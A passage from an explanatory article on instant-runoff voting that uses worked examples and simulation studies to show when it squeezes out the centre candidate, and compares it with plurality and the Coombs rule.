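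Among four candidates, the median candidate must therefore stand second from one end. Here the candidates are L, C, R1 and R2 from left to right, and C is the median candidate. The mirror image works the same way. The table shows one election for each rank C can have at the first count, with voters spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| C's place | Positions of L, C, R1, R2 | First preferences (%) | First two out | Plurality elects | IRV elects |
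|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10, 0.50, 0.78, 0.90 | 30, 34, 20, 16 | R2, L | C | C |
| Second | 0.20, 0.50, 0.79, 1.00 | 35, 29.5, 25, 10.5 | R2, C | L | R1 |
| Third | 0.12, 0.48, 0.66, 0.76 | 30, 27, 14, 29 | R1, L | L | C |
| Fourth | 0.38, 0.50, 0.60, 0.85 | 44, 11, 17.5, 27.5 | C, R1 | L | L |

When C leads, plurality and IRV both elect C. In the table's example, R2 drops out first and all of R2's votes pass to R1, who overtakes C by 36 per cent to 34. L, still on 30, drops out next, which gives C 64 per cent. If L drops out first, C has a majority at once. Grofman and Feld's written proof omits the case where R1 drops out first, but C wins there too. R1's votes go to C and R2, so L stays behind C, and the next candidate out is L or R2. C then either wins with L's votes or beats L head to head.

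When C is second, plurality elects someone else, but IRV elects C unless the first transfer lifts the third-placed candidate above C. That happens in the table, where R2's votes raise R1 from 25 to 35.5 per cent and leave C last of three. In the earlier count with candidates at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.85, the median candidate was also second but survived the transfer.

When C is third, the result depends on who is last. If L is last, all of L's votes pass to C, who then has a majority. If R2 is last, C loses, because R2's votes go to R1, who was already ahead of C. If R1 is last, R1's votes split between C and R2, and C may gain enough to avoid being last in the next round. In the table's example, C rises from 27 to 32 per cent, passes L and wins.

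A median candidate with the fewest first preferences loses under both rules. In the last row, C has only 11 per cent of first preferences, although C would beat L head-to-head by 56 to 44 and the other two candidates by 55 to 45 and 67.5 to 32.5.

### The lone rival

C wins if it starts ahead of L. L is C's only rival on the left, and C stands between L and everyone else, so L cannot gain a vote until C drops out. C therefore stays ahead of L and cannot be last while L remains. Once L drops out, C has the vote of everyone who prefers C to the nearest rival on the right, and those voters are a majority because C is the median candidate.

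C therefore only has to be ahead of L. When C is second at the first count, C is in danger only if L is first.

The number of rivals on the right makes no difference either. If L stands at 0.06, C at 0.50 and four more candidates at 0.64, 0.76, 0.88 and 1.00, C starts with 29 per cent and L with 28, and C wins however the votes on the right combine. The same reasoning applies whenever the median candidate has at most one rival on one side. A median candidate who leads the first count can therefore lose only with at least two rivals on each side, which requires at least five candidates in total.

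If C starts behind L in a four-way race, C can still win, but needs help:

- If R2 drops out first, R1 inherits all of R2's votes. C survives only by having more votes than R1 and R2 combined.
- If R1 drops out first, C gains the part of R1's vote that lies nearer to C than to R2. C survives if that is enough to pass L or to stay ahead of R2.

With evenly spread voters, C's gain when R1 is eliminated is half the distance between R1 and R2. In the third row of the table, C gains 5 points and needed just over 3 to pass L.

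### Better than plurality, but still open to a squeeze

Grofman and Feld's result rules out elections in which plurality elects the median candidate and IRV does not, but both rules can still fail to elect that candidate, as in the second row of the table. There, C would beat L by 65 to 35 and R1 by 64.5 to 35.5, but plurality elects L, at 0.20. IRV eliminates R2 and then C, after which R1, at 0.79, beats L by 50.5 to 49.5.

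Four-way contests of this kind came up in a debate about ethnic conflict. The political scientist Donald Horowitz had recommended IRV for divided societies, arguing that it favours moderates. In 2004 Fraenkel and Grofman modelled his argument with two ethnic groups, each split between a moderate and a radical party, and with voters on a line running from one group's radicals to the other's. They found that radical parties can win even though preferences are single-peaked. In a later reply, *The Merits of Neo Downsian Modeling of the Alternative Vote*, they repeated that a moderate party may lose under IRV even when it is the median voter's first choice, and doubted that real elections always meet the conditions for it to win. With these four parties, the median party wins if it outpolls its own group's radicals, whatever happens on the other side. If it does not, it may lose once the other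 group's voters unite behind one party.

Grofman and Feld wrote to recommend a different rule, named after the psychologist Clyde Coombs. It also eliminates candidates one at a time, but it eliminates whoever has the most last places. On a line with complete, sincere rankings, it always elects the median candidate. Nobody ranks C last while rivals remain on both sides, and if all the remaining rivals are on one side, a majority ranks the farthest of them last. In the fourth row of the table, 61.5 per cent of voters rank R2 last, so R2 is eliminated first. Then 51 per cent rank L last, so L is eliminated and C beats R1 in the final round. The centre squeeze therefore comes from judging candidates by first preferences, not from eliminating them one by one.

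People disagree about whether C should win that election. Robert Richie, whose organisation campaigned for IRV in the United States, told Grofman and Feld that a "wishy-washy" candidate with little first-round support may be a poor choice, even if they are the Condorcet winner. The Coombs rule also gives voters an obvious tactic, which is to rank their favourite's strongest rival last. Grofman and Feld accept that voters would probably do this more often than they would try the subtler tactics that work under IRV.

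Their guarantee for IRV also depends on voters ranking enough candidates. In the first row of the table, once R2 has dropped out, L has 30 per cent, C 34 and R1 36. If all of L's supporters had named only L, their ballots would be exhausted and R1 would beat C by 36 to 34, although C led the first count and would have won under plurality. This would be an extreme case, because C wins if more than one in fifteen of L's supporters mark C as their next choice.

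### Where the new candidate stands

The guarantee compares two rules for a fixed set of candidates, so it doesn't cover adding a fourth candidate to a three-way race. The effect of that addition depends on the newcomer's position on the line. The newcomer can change the IRV winner only if they outlast at least one other candidate, because if they are eliminated first, the count continues exactly as if only the other three had run.

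A newcomer at the edge of the field can help the median candidate but cannot hurt them. Without R2, the election in the third row has L on 30 per cent, C on 27 and R1 on 43. C is eliminated first, and R1 beats L by 61 to 39. When R2 enters at 0.76, it takes so many of R1's votes that R1 is eliminated first instead, and C wins. R2 is therefore a spoiler for R1, and its entry produces a more moderate winner.

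A new candidate at the edge never makes C lose an election that C would otherwise have won. C's first preferences stay the same, because R1 stands between C and the newcomer. If C was ahead of L, the lone-rival argument still applies. If C was ahead of R1, then R1 and R2 now share the vote that R1 had alone, so C has more first preferences than the two combined.

A newcomer in the middle can do real damage. Suppose three candidates stand at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.82, with 30, 31 and 39 per cent of first preferences. The candidate at 0.20 drops out, and the one at 0.40 wins by 61 to 39. Now a fourth candidate enters at 0.50, exactly where the median voter stands. The first count becomes:

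- 0.20: 30 per cent
- 0.40: 15 per cent
- 0.50: 21 per cent
- 0.82: 34 per cent

The candidate at 0.40 drops out, and a third of that candidate's votes go to the candidate at 0.20. The candidate at 0.20 now has 35 per cent, the newcomer 31 and the other remaining candidate 34, so the newcomer drops out too. The candidate at 0.20 then wins by 51 to 49. By standing at the ideal position, the newcomer has changed the winner from the candidate at 0.40 to the one at 0.20.

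In that example the two moderates together hold 36 per cent of first preferences, more than either flank candidate. IRV is supposed to let similar candidates run without splitting their vote. It would have done so here if all the votes for the candidate at 0.40 had transferred to the one at 0.50, but on a line some of a moderate's supporters prefer the nearer flank candidate to the other moderate.

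### A winner no more extreme than plurality's

IRV also does at least as well as plurality when neither rule elects the median candidate. Atkinson and Ganz showed that with three candidates and a balanced electorate, the IRV winner is never farther from the centre than the plurality winner. The same is true with four candidates if voters are symmetrically distributed and rank the candidates by distance from their own positions.

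In an IRV count where no candidate starts with a majority, the plurality winner, P, leads the first round and so cannot be eliminated first. If P reaches the final round, the winner is either P or a candidate who beats P head to head. Any such candidate is nearer than P to the median voter, who is at the centre if voters are distributed symmetrically.

That leaves elections in which P is eliminated second, with the fewest votes of the three remaining candidates. P was ahead of both rivals before the first transfer and is behind both after it, so both must have gained votes. An eliminated candidate's votes go only to the neighbours on each side, so the first candidate eliminated, E, must have been between the two rivals. P is therefore at one end of the line. From that end, the order is P, N, E, F, where N is P's neighbour and F is at the far end.

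N must now win. At the first count, P had more votes than F, and N had at least as many as E, who was last, so P and N together had more than E and F together. In the final round, N has at least N's own first-count votes and all of P's, while F has at most F's own and E's.

N also stands nearer to the centre than P. Everyone who prefers P to N ranks P first, because N stands between P and the other candidates. P had no majority of first preferences, so N beats P head to head.

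For example, suppose voters are spread evenly and P stands at 0.20, N at 0.34, E at 0.72 and F at 0.76. Their first-choice shares are 27, 26, 21 and 26 per cent. When E is eliminated, N rises to 28 and F to 45, leaving P last with 27. P's votes then go to N, who beats F by 55 to 45. Plurality would have elected P, who is almost twice as far from the centre as N.

The improvement can also be tiny. In the second row of the earlier table, IRV replaces a winner 0.30 from the centre with one 0.29 from it, while a candidate exactly at the centre loses.

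The proof uses symmetry only to put the median voter at the centre of the line. Without symmetry, the IRV winner is still at least as close to the median voter as the plurality winner is. The claim can also be stated in terms of one-to-one contests, without distances. With single-peaked, complete rankings and up to four candidates, the IRV winner never loses a one-to-one contest to the plurality winner. Grofman and Feld's result follows directly, because a plurality winner who is also the Condorcet winner would beat any other candidate one to one, and so must be the IRV winner.

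The limit of four matters because, with four candidates, only one candidate's votes transfer before three remain. With five, two candidates' votes transfer, and each transfer can put a different rival ahead of the leader.

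## What does a weak fifth candidate change?

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and candidates stand at 0.20, 0.50, 0.79 and 1.00. As shown earlier, plurality elects the candidate at 0.20, and IRV elects the one at 0.79 after eliminating the median candidate at 0.50. A fifth candidate then enters at 0.00 and takes 10 per cent of first preferences, all from the candidate at 0.20. The shares, from left to right, become 10, 25, 29.5, 25 and 10.5 per cent.

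The median candidate now leads the first count and would win under plurality, but IRV still elects the candidate at 0.79. So the guarantee that IRV elects the median candidate whenever plurality does, which holds for up to four candidates, fails with five.

IRV eliminates the newcomer first, and the newcomer's 10 points go back to the candidate at 0.20, who now has 35 per cent. It then eliminates the candidate at 1.00, whose votes raise the candidate at 0.79 to 35.5 per cent. The median candidate had lost no votes to either of them, so stays at 29.5 per cent and falls from first place to last of the remaining three.

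The newcomer made no difference to IRV. The table builds up the same field one candidate at a time.

| Candidates | First preferences (%) | Plurality elects | IRV elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.79 | 35, 29.5, 35.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.79, 1.00 | 35, 29.5, 25, 10.5 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.00, 0.20, 0.50, 0.79, 1.00 | 10, 25, 29.5, 25, 10.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Under plurality, the winner changes each time a weak candidate enters. The median candidate wins only because the vote is split on both sides. IRV undoes both splits by transferring the weak candidates' votes, which leaves the three-way contest in the first row, where the median candidate is eliminated.

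### Two rivals on each side

The five candidates, from left to right, are A, L, C, R and B, with first-preference shares a, l, c, r and b. C is the median candidate. If A and B are the first two eliminated, their votes go to L and R respectively, and C finishes last of the remaining three when c is smaller than both a + l and r + b. Plurality elects C when c is larger than each of the other four shares. In this case, instant-runoff and plurality therefore elect different candidates when C has more first preferences than any single rival, but fewer than the two candidates to its left combined and fewer than the two to its right combined. This requires c to be between a fifth and a third.

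The lone-rival argument shows that the failure needs two rivals on each side of C, but A and B need not be eliminated first. Suppose A, L, C, R and B stand at 0.18, 0.22, 0.50, 0.78 and 0.88. Their shares are 20, 16, 28, 19 and 17 per cent. L is eliminated first, and 14 points of its share go to A but only 2 to C. B is eliminated next, and its votes raise R to 36 per cent. C is then eliminated with 30 per cent, behind A with 34 and R with 36.

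Grofman and Feld published the first five-candidate example in the paper that proved the four-candidate guarantee. On a scale from 0 to 100, their candidates stand at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. (Their diagram misprints 71 as 79, but the median candidate would lose either way.) The exact shares are 19, 20.5, 21, 20.5 and 19 per cent, so the median candidate leads and no candidate is weak. After the two outermost candidates drop out, the median candidate still has 21 per cent, while the other two have 39.5 each, and is eliminated.

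Tomlinson and colleagues use a field with weaker outer candidates to show that, with five or more candidates, the IRV winner can be more extreme than the plurality winner. They place one candidate just above 0 and the others at 1/5, 1/2, 4/5 and 1. If the first stands at 0.01, the median candidate leads with 30 per cent, and the outer two have 10.5 and 10 per cent. Extra candidates can stand between 0 and 0.01 without changing the outcome, so the same failure can occur in any larger field.

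| Positions | First preferences (%) | When three remain (%) | IRV elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00, 0.20, 0.50, 0.79, 1.00 | 10, 25, 29.5, 25, 10.5 | 35, 29.5, 35.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.09, 0.29, 0.50, 0.71, 0.91 | 19, 20.5, 21, 20.5, 19 | 39.5, 21, 39.5 | 0.29 or 0.71 (tie) |
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 1.00 | 10.5, 24.5, 30, 25, 10 | 35, 30, 35 | 0.20 or 0.80 (tie) |
| 0.00, 0.02, 0.50, 0.53, 1.00 | 1, 25, 25.5, 25, 23.5 | 26, 25.5, 48.5 | 0.53 |

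### How weak the fifth candidate can be

In the last row, the candidate at 0.00 has only 1 per cent of first preferences. Without that candidate, the one at 0.02 would have 26 per cent and win under plurality. With that candidate in the race, the one at 0.02 loses a point, and the median candidate, at 0.50, wins under plurality by half a point. IRV eliminates the candidate at 0.00 first, which returns the point to the one at 0.02. It then eliminates the candidates at 1.00 and 0.50, in that order, and the candidate at 0.53 beats the one at 0.02 in the final round by 72.5 to 27.5 per cent.

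This failure hardly matters, because the IRV winner stands 0.03 from the median voter and would lose to the median candidate by only 51.5 to 48.5. With evenly spread voters, a very weak fifth candidate can never cause a much worse failure. Suppose the fifth candidate, A, is the leftmost and has a share a of the vote, and C stands at 0.50. The border between A and L is at least halfway from 0 to L, so L can stand no farther right than 2a. For IRV to eliminate C, C's share, (R − L)/2, must be smaller than the combined share of A and L, which is (L + 0.50)/2. R must therefore be less than 2L + 0.50, and so less than 0.50 + 4a. If A has 1 per cent, R is less than 0.04 from the median voter and easily beats L in the final round.

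The limit depends on voters being spread evenly. If they follow a bell curve instead, a candidate at the edge can have very few supporters even without another extremist nearby. In one example, voters are normally distributed and the five candidates stand at −3.5, −0.85, 0, 0.83 and 3.5 standard deviations from the median voter. Their shares are about 1.5, 32.1, 32.6, 32.4 and 1.5 per cent. The median candidate wins narrowly under plurality. Under IRV, the two fringe candidates' votes transfer to the candidates at −0.85 and 0.83, the median candidate is eliminated in third place, and the candidate at 0.83 wins. About 30 per cent of the electorate lies between that winner and the median voter, although each fringe candidate had only about 1.5 per cent of the vote.

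### Why the first candidate out cannot change an IRV result

Like a fourth candidate, a fifth candidate whom IRV eliminates first does not change who wins, because the rest of the count runs as if that candidate had never stood. This is true even if the candidates don't lie on a left–right line, as long as voters rank every candidate and rank the others in the same order whether or not the fifth stands.

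It also holds for several weak candidates at once. Suppose a group of candidates has fewer first preferences in total than any single candidate outside the group. Until an outsider is eliminated, members of the group can hold only votes that began as first preferences for someone in the group. Each member therefore has fewer votes than every outsider, so the whole group is eliminated before any outsider is. The same outsiders would remain if some or all of the group were removed beforehand. In the opening example, the candidates at 0.00 and 1.00 have 20.5 per cent between them and each of the other three has at least 25 per cent, so neither affects who wins under IRV.

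An entrant can therefore change the result only if the entrant and all the weaker candidates together have at least as many first preferences as the next candidate up.

An entrant who does have enough votes can do a lot of damage. Candidates at 0.05, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.93 start with 17.5, 22.5, 31.5 and 28.5 per cent. The candidate at 0.05 drops out, then the one at 0.93, and the median candidate wins by 60 to 40. If a fifth candidate enters at 0.71, the first count is:

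- 0.05: 17.5 per cent
- 0.30: 22.5 per cent
- 0.50: 20.5 per cent
- 0.71: 21.5 per cent
- 0.93: 18 per cent

The candidates at 0.05 and 0.93 are again eliminated first, but the votes for the candidate at 0.93 now go to the entrant. The candidate at 0.30 then has 40 per cent, the median candidate 20.5 and the entrant 39.5. The median candidate is eliminated next, and the candidate at 0.30 beats the entrant by 50.5 to 49.5.

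The entrant is a spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. Everyone who ranked the entrant first preferred the median candidate to the winner. Plurality does no better here, since it elects the median candidate without the entrant and the candidate at 0.30 with the entrant. IRV protects voters from spoilers with little support, but not from those strong enough to reach the last rounds.

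### When ballots are short

The protection is weaker when voters don't rank everyone. In the opening example, some of the newcomer's supporters would have ranked the candidate at 0.20 first if the newcomer had stayed out. If more than 55 per cent of them rank only the newcomer, their ballots leave the count when the newcomer is eliminated. The candidate at 0.20 then gets back fewer than 4.5 points, stays behind the median candidate and drops out third. The median candidate wins, so the newcomer has changed the IRV winner, in this case for the better, despite being eliminated first.

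Limits on the number of rankings can have a similar effect on voters who are willing to rank everyone, because a weak candidate takes up one of their rankings. Suppose that candidates stand at 0.20, 0.37 and 0.78 and voters may rank only two. In the first count, the candidates get 28.5, 29 and 42.5 per cent. The candidate at 0.20 is eliminated, and all those votes pass to the candidate at 0.37, who wins by 57.5 to 42.5.

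Now a fourth candidate enters at 0.00, takes 10 per cent and is eliminated first. With complete ballots, the candidate at 0.37 would still win by the same margin. But if voters can rank only two candidates, the newcomer's supporters rank the newcomer and the candidate at 0.20, and their ballots are exhausted once both are eliminated. Supporters of the candidate at 0.20 who stand to the left of 0.185 rank the newcomer second, so their ballots are exhausted too. In total, 18.5 per cent of ballots are exhausted, almost twice the newcomer's vote. The candidate at 0.37 gains only 10 points and loses to the candidate at 0.78 by 42.5 to 39.

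Many American cities limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Oakland allows three and New York City five, according to Tomlinson and colleagues' work on ballot length. A Minneapolis ballot they reproduce offers three choices among more than a dozen candidates for mayor, while one from Portland, Maine, lets voters rank all 15. The clerk of Salt Lake County, after running Utah's first IRV election, asked for a limit of three or five because she thought longer rankings confused voters.

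Tomlinson and colleagues ask how many different candidates could win the same election if only the number of lines on the ballot changed. With k candidates and unrestricted rankings, up to k − 1 of them can win. With single-peaked preferences and five or more candidates, the number of possible winners can't reach k − 1, but it still grows with the field. Their construction gives three different winners with six candidates and four with ten. It places the potential winners in order along the left–right line and fills the gaps between them with minor candidates, whose supporters' ballots run out at different lengths.

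Such cases are contrived, so they also simulated elections with evenly spread voters and up to 40 candidates. Ballots that let voters rank more than half of the candidates almost always produced the same winner as complete ballots. Three rankings should therefore nearly always be enough for five candidates on a left–right line. They are not enough in larger fields. With nine candidates, ballots with three rankings produced the same winner as complete ballots less than half the time.

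Results from real ballots are less sensitive to ballot length. Tomlinson and colleagues shortened the ballots from 168 elections, most of which had used IRV, and found that the winner depended on ballot length in a quarter of them. Only one election had three different winners across the lengths tested. The one-quarter figure probably overstates the risk from the limits that cities use, because it includes ballots cut to a single choice, which amounts to plurality. More than half of the elections also came from unnamed organisations, some with very few voters. The shortened ballots also don't show how people would have voted if they had known about the limit, since voters who can rank only a few candidates have a reason to include a strong one.

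### Eliminating the candidate with the most last places

The Coombs rule, which Grofman and Feld recommended, eliminates the candidate with the most last places in each round. In the election with the entrant at 0.71, voters to the right of 0.49, who are 51 per cent of the electorate, rank the candidate at 0.05 last, so that candidate is eliminated first. The candidate at 0.93 is eliminated next, with 61.5 per cent of last places, and then the entrant, with 50.5 per cent. The median candidate beats the remaining rival, at 0.30, by 60 to 40.

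If rankings are complete and sincere, the median candidate always wins in this way on a line, however many candidates stand. This is because nobody ranks the median candidate last while that candidate has rivals on both sides. Once all the remaining rivals are on one side, a majority ranks the farthest of them last.

Some versions of the rule stop as soon as a candidate has a majority of first preferences, while others continue until one candidate remains. *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012) shows that the two versions can elect different candidates when rankings are unrestricted. On a line, both versions elect the same candidate, because only the median candidate can have a majority of first preferences.

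Therefore, no losing candidate, weak or strong, can be a spoiler under the Coombs rule on a line. A new candidate changes the winner only by becoming the median candidate and winning. McCune and Wilson's result on last places means only that, on a line with complete ballots, IRV never elects the candidate whom the Coombs rule would remove first.

Grofman and Feld also cite a test on real ballots from five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. The researchers filled in the incomplete rankings in two ways, which made ten elections. Each had a Condorcet winner. The Coombs rule elected that candidate all ten times, IRV eight times and plurality five. The sample is small, since the ten elections come from five sets of ballots, and the voters were members of one profession.

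### What the Coombs rule gets wrong

The rule's greatest weakness is burying, the tactic of ranking a strong rival last. In the same five-candidate election, 40 per cent of voters prefer the candidate at 0.30 to the median candidate. If they all move the median candidate to the bottom of their ballots and change nothing else, the candidate at 0.05 still goes out first. But in the second round the median candidate has 40 per cent of last places, the candidate at 0.30 has 38.5 and the one at 0.93 has 21.5. The median candidate goes out, and the candidate at 0.30 wins.

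The plan needs nearly all of those voters to take part. But the 39.5 per cent who prefer the entrant at 0.71 are tempted to do the same, and if both groups bury the median candidate, that candidate receives 79.5 per cent of last places and is eliminated immediately. The candidate at 0.30 then wins, as under IRV with sincere voting. The entrant's supporters have therefore helped elect someone they like less than the candidate they buried.

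Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated eight voting rules and found IRV the least vulnerable to strategic voting and the Coombs rule among the most. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, explains the difference with a model in which each voter adopts one common ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate, some group of voters can almost always gain by voting insincerely if θ is below a threshold that depends on the voting rule, and almost never if θ is above it. With five candidates, the threshold is 0 for IRV, 3/13 (about 0.23) for plurality and 2/7 (about 0.29) for the Coombs rule.

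The random rankings in this model do not follow a left–right line, but Durand checked the predictions against film ratings from Netflix and ballots from American elections. In the Netflix data, the Coombs rule was even easier to manipulate than the model predicts. In an earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), Durand found that in about 96 per cent of cases in each dataset, no group could have gained by voting insincerely under IRV.

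Every centre squeeze falls in the other 4 per cent. When IRV rejects a Condorcet winner, a majority of voters prefer that candidate to the one elected, and they could have elected their preferred candidate by ranking that candidate first. IRV's good record therefore depends partly on squeezes being rare.

The Coombs rule's guarantee of electing the Condorcet winner also depends on the left–right line. Grofman and Feld acknowledge that with two dimensions the rule can eliminate a Condorcet winner, even one who leads on first preferences. If voters dislike the middle option most, IRV always elects the Condorcet winner, but the Coombs rule may not. Their example is Americans during the Vietnam War who wanted either all-out victory or immediate withdrawal, and liked a limited war least. They think such preferences are much rarer than single-peaked ones, and doubt that opponents of the war shared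 them. Under either rule, a candidate who would have won can lose because some voters ranked that candidate higher.

Incomplete ballots are a more practical obstacle to the Coombs rule, because a ballot that names two of five candidates does not show who is last. Stein (2023), in *Partially Informed Elections*, had to adapt the rule before testing it on shortened ballots. In simulations with four to seven candidates, Coombs was the least likely of four methods to elect the same candidate from shortened ballots as from complete ones. Stein did not include IRV and drew the rankings from a model without a left–right line, so the result is little evidence of how Coombs and IRV compare in the elections discussed here.

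Suppose the five-candidate election with the entrant at 0.71 uses the Coombs rule, voters may rank only two candidates, and officials count every unranked candidate as last on that ballot. The rule first eliminates the two outer candidates, as IRV does. Of the remaining three, the candidate at 0.30 is missing from 49.5 per cent of ballots, the entrant from 50.5 and the median candidate from 56, because voters towards either end rank two candidates on their own side. The rule therefore eliminates the median candidate and elects the candidate at 0.30, who also wins under IRV.

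## How often is the centre candidate squeezed in simulated elections?

Hand-picked positions can show only that a centre squeeze is possible. To estimate how often one happens, researchers draw voters and candidates at random, count the ballots and repeat the process thousands of times. They usually report Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. On a line there is always a Condorcet winner, ties aside, so IRV's efficiency is 100 per cent minus the rate of centre squeezes.

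### Three candidates on a line

The simplest case can be worked out without simulation. Voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and three candidates take random positions on the same line. Half the time, both rivals are on the same side of the Condorcet winner, who then wins a majority in the first round. Otherwise, the Condorcet winner stands between the two rivals and may be eliminated.

Across all positions, the centre candidate is squeezed out in 7 elections in 36. IRV therefore elects the Condorcet winner in 80.6 per cent of elections, compared with 61.1 per cent (11 in 18) under plurality. The squeeze rate is two in three in Atkinson and Ganz's model, which always puts a candidate at the median with a rival on each side.

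If the three candidates come only from the middle half of the line, between 0.25 and 0.75, the middle candidate's vote share can't exceed a quarter, because it is half the distance between the other two. The middle candidate therefore comes last whenever nobody has a majority. In these elections, IRV squeezes out the Condorcet winner half the time, so its efficiency falls to 50 per cent, the same as plurality's.

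The voters are the same in both cases. Only the relative dispersion of the candidates has changed.

### Four and five candidates

Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, compared four voting rules when voters and candidates have positions on several issues. They used four candidates, four issues and electorates of 21 or 1,000 voters, with candidates spread less widely than the voters, as widely or more widely. Merrill used five candidates, 201 voters and either two or four issues, with candidates spread as widely as the voters or half as widely. In both studies, voters' positions on each issue follow a bell curve.

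The efficiencies below come from Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, which reprints results from both. The four-candidate rows are from simulations with 1,000 voters, and the five-candidate rows are from simulations with issues unrelated to one another.

| Candidates | Issues | Spread of candidates | IRV (%) | Plurality (%) | Coombs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Narrower than voters' | 32 | 27 | 81 |
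| 4 | 4 | Same as voters' | 60 | 33 | 99 |
| 4 | 4 | Wider than voters' | 84 | 70 | 99 |
| 5 | 2 | Half of voters' | 38 | 27 | 90 |
| 5 | 2 | Same as voters' | 83 | 61 | 95 |
| 5 | 4 | Half of voters' | 72 | 42 | 94 |
| 5 | 4 | Same as voters' | 97 | 81 | 97 |

IRV's efficiency, or how often it elects the Condorcet winner, ranges from 32 to 97 per cent. It beats plurality in every row, but by only 5 percentage points in the first row. The Coombs rule does much better when candidates are bunched, although the simulated voters always rank sincerely and are not placed on a single line.

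Accurate Democracy also reports that IRV's efficiency falls as candidates are added. In these results, where the candidates stand matters more than how many there are, since IRV does better with five widely spread candidates than with four bunched ones.

IRV does better when there are more issues, because a candidate is harder to surround. It takes two rivals on a line, three on a plane and five in four dimensions. A candidate in a five-way race has only four rivals, so with four issues there is always some direction in which the centre candidate has no competitor. If the issues are correlated, a voter's position on one partly predicts their position on the others, so the space is more like a line. When Merrill set the correlation at 0.5, IRV's efficiency with equally spread candidates fell from 83 to 78 per cent for two issues and from 97 to 86 per cent for four. With bunched candidates,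 it fell to 34 per cent for two issues and 50 per cent for four.

This may also be why Chamberlin and Cohen found an efficiency of only 60 per cent with equally spread candidates, since some issues in their model had correlations above 0.7.

Both studies also simulated elections in which each voter had a random ranking and no position. IRV then elected the Condorcet winner 92 per cent of the time with four candidates and 88 per cent with five. These electorates have no centre, so the results are little evidence of how often a centre candidate is squeezed.

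IRV's efficiency also depends on the size of the electorate. With bunched candidates, it was 72 per cent among 21 voters and 32 per cent among 1,000. A centre candidate can probably survive more often in a small group because a few extra supporters may happen to be nearby.

### How much a squeeze costs

Efficiency does not distinguish a narrow miss from a bad result. Chamberlin and Cohen also recorded where the winner ranked among the candidates by distance from the centre of the electorate. With four bunched candidates and 1,000 voters, IRV elected the closest candidate 33 per cent of the time, the second closest 33 per cent, the third closest 29 per cent and the farthest 5 per cent. A random choice would elect the closest 25 per cent of the time. Plurality elected the farthest candidate in 38 per cent of elections, more often than it elected any of the others.

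IRV avoids the worst candidate far more reliably than it elects the best, because the farthest candidate usually loses every one-to-one contest, including any final round.

Merrill also scored voting rules by how satisfied voters are with the winner on average. A score of 100 means the rule always elects the candidate with the highest average satisfaction, and 0 means it does no better than a random choice. With five candidates and two unrelated issues, IRV scored 91 when candidates were as spread out as voters and 52 when they were half as spread out. Plurality scored 74 and 22 in the same two cases.

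These scores are relative to the differences between the candidates. IRV makes most of its mistakes when the candidates are close together, and electing the wrong one then harms voters less. Squeezes harm voters more in polarised electorates, where the flank candidates can stand farther out.

### Polarised and lopsided electorates

McCune and Wilson simulated three-candidate elections on a line with three kinds of electorate: one central peak, two equal peaks, and two peaks with the left 50% larger than the right. They ran 100,000 elections for each kind, with 1,001 voters per election, and drew the candidates from the same distribution as the voters.

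They studied the reinforcement paradox. An election is open to this paradox if someone could divide its ballots into two groups so that a losing candidate would win in each group. They report separately how often the candidate with the fewest first preferences could win both groups. On a line with complete rankings, their conditions for this reduce to nobody having a majority and the middle candidate coming last with more than a quarter of first preferences. Every such election is a centre squeeze, but the figures leave out squeezes in which the centre candidate has a quarter or less.

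| Electorate | Elections without a majority (%) | Squeezes with over a quarter of the vote (% of all elections) | The same (% of elections without a majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central peak | 41.5 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Two equal peaks | 49.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Two unequal peaks | 43.3 | 6.5 | 14.9 |

Counting only squeezes where the centre candidate has more than a quarter of the vote can leave out most of them. If voters are evenly spread, 19.4 per cent of elections end in a squeeze, but only 6.9 per cent end in one that meets this cut-off. Polarisation takes first preferences from the centre, so it probably moves many squeezes below the cut-off. The similar rates for one peak and two equal peaks are therefore weak evidence that polarisation does no harm.

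Making the two peaks unequal raises the rate of narrow squeezes by more than half. McCune and Wilson tentatively suggest that this is because the flank candidates tend to stand near the two peaks, which puts the centre candidate on the slope of the larger one, where there are more voters. The centre candidate would then have more first preferences when eliminated, which could push more squeezes over the cut-off even if the total number of squeezes did not rise. The figures therefore don't establish that lopsided electorates produce more squeezes overall.

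Ornstein and Norman (2014), in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, simulate a related problem and report a higher figure. They estimate that in at least 15 per cent of competitive three-candidate elections, the winner could have lost by gaining support. On a line, this can happen only if the centre candidate was squeezed. The winner's new supporters must come from the other finalist, who is then eliminated instead of the centre candidate, and the centre candidate wins the final round. The 15 per cent is not a squeeze rate, however, because it leaves out uncompetitive elections and squeezes that extra support would not have reversed.

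### Building the electorate from a survey

All these electorates are invented, but *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, which has more than 50,000 respondents. As McCune and colleagues describe it, the model places voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, divided into five equal sections. Strong Democrats go in the leftmost section, weaker Democrats and people who lean Democratic in the next, and people who identify with neither party in the middle. Weaker Republicans and people who lean Republican go in the fourth section, and strong Republicans in the rightmost.

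For each state, the model creates 100,000 voters and runs 100,000 elections. Each election has four candidates drawn at random from the voters, the same number that advance to Alaska's general election, and every voter ranks all four from nearest to farthest. In most states, IRV winners stood much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners did. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz concluded that "IRV cannot be expected to effectively lead to representative outcomes" compared with other systems.

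McCune and colleagues objected to how this model places voters, because someone far to the left may think little of the Democratic Party, and someone who identifies with neither party may be a right-wing libertarian. They instead used where respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, which gives most states three peaks rather than two. They also made a two-peaked version by moving many "middle of the road" respondents towards the party they identify with. When voters rank every candidate, the two-peaked version gives gaps between IRV and Condorcet winners that largely match those in the original study.

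They then changed how voters behave:

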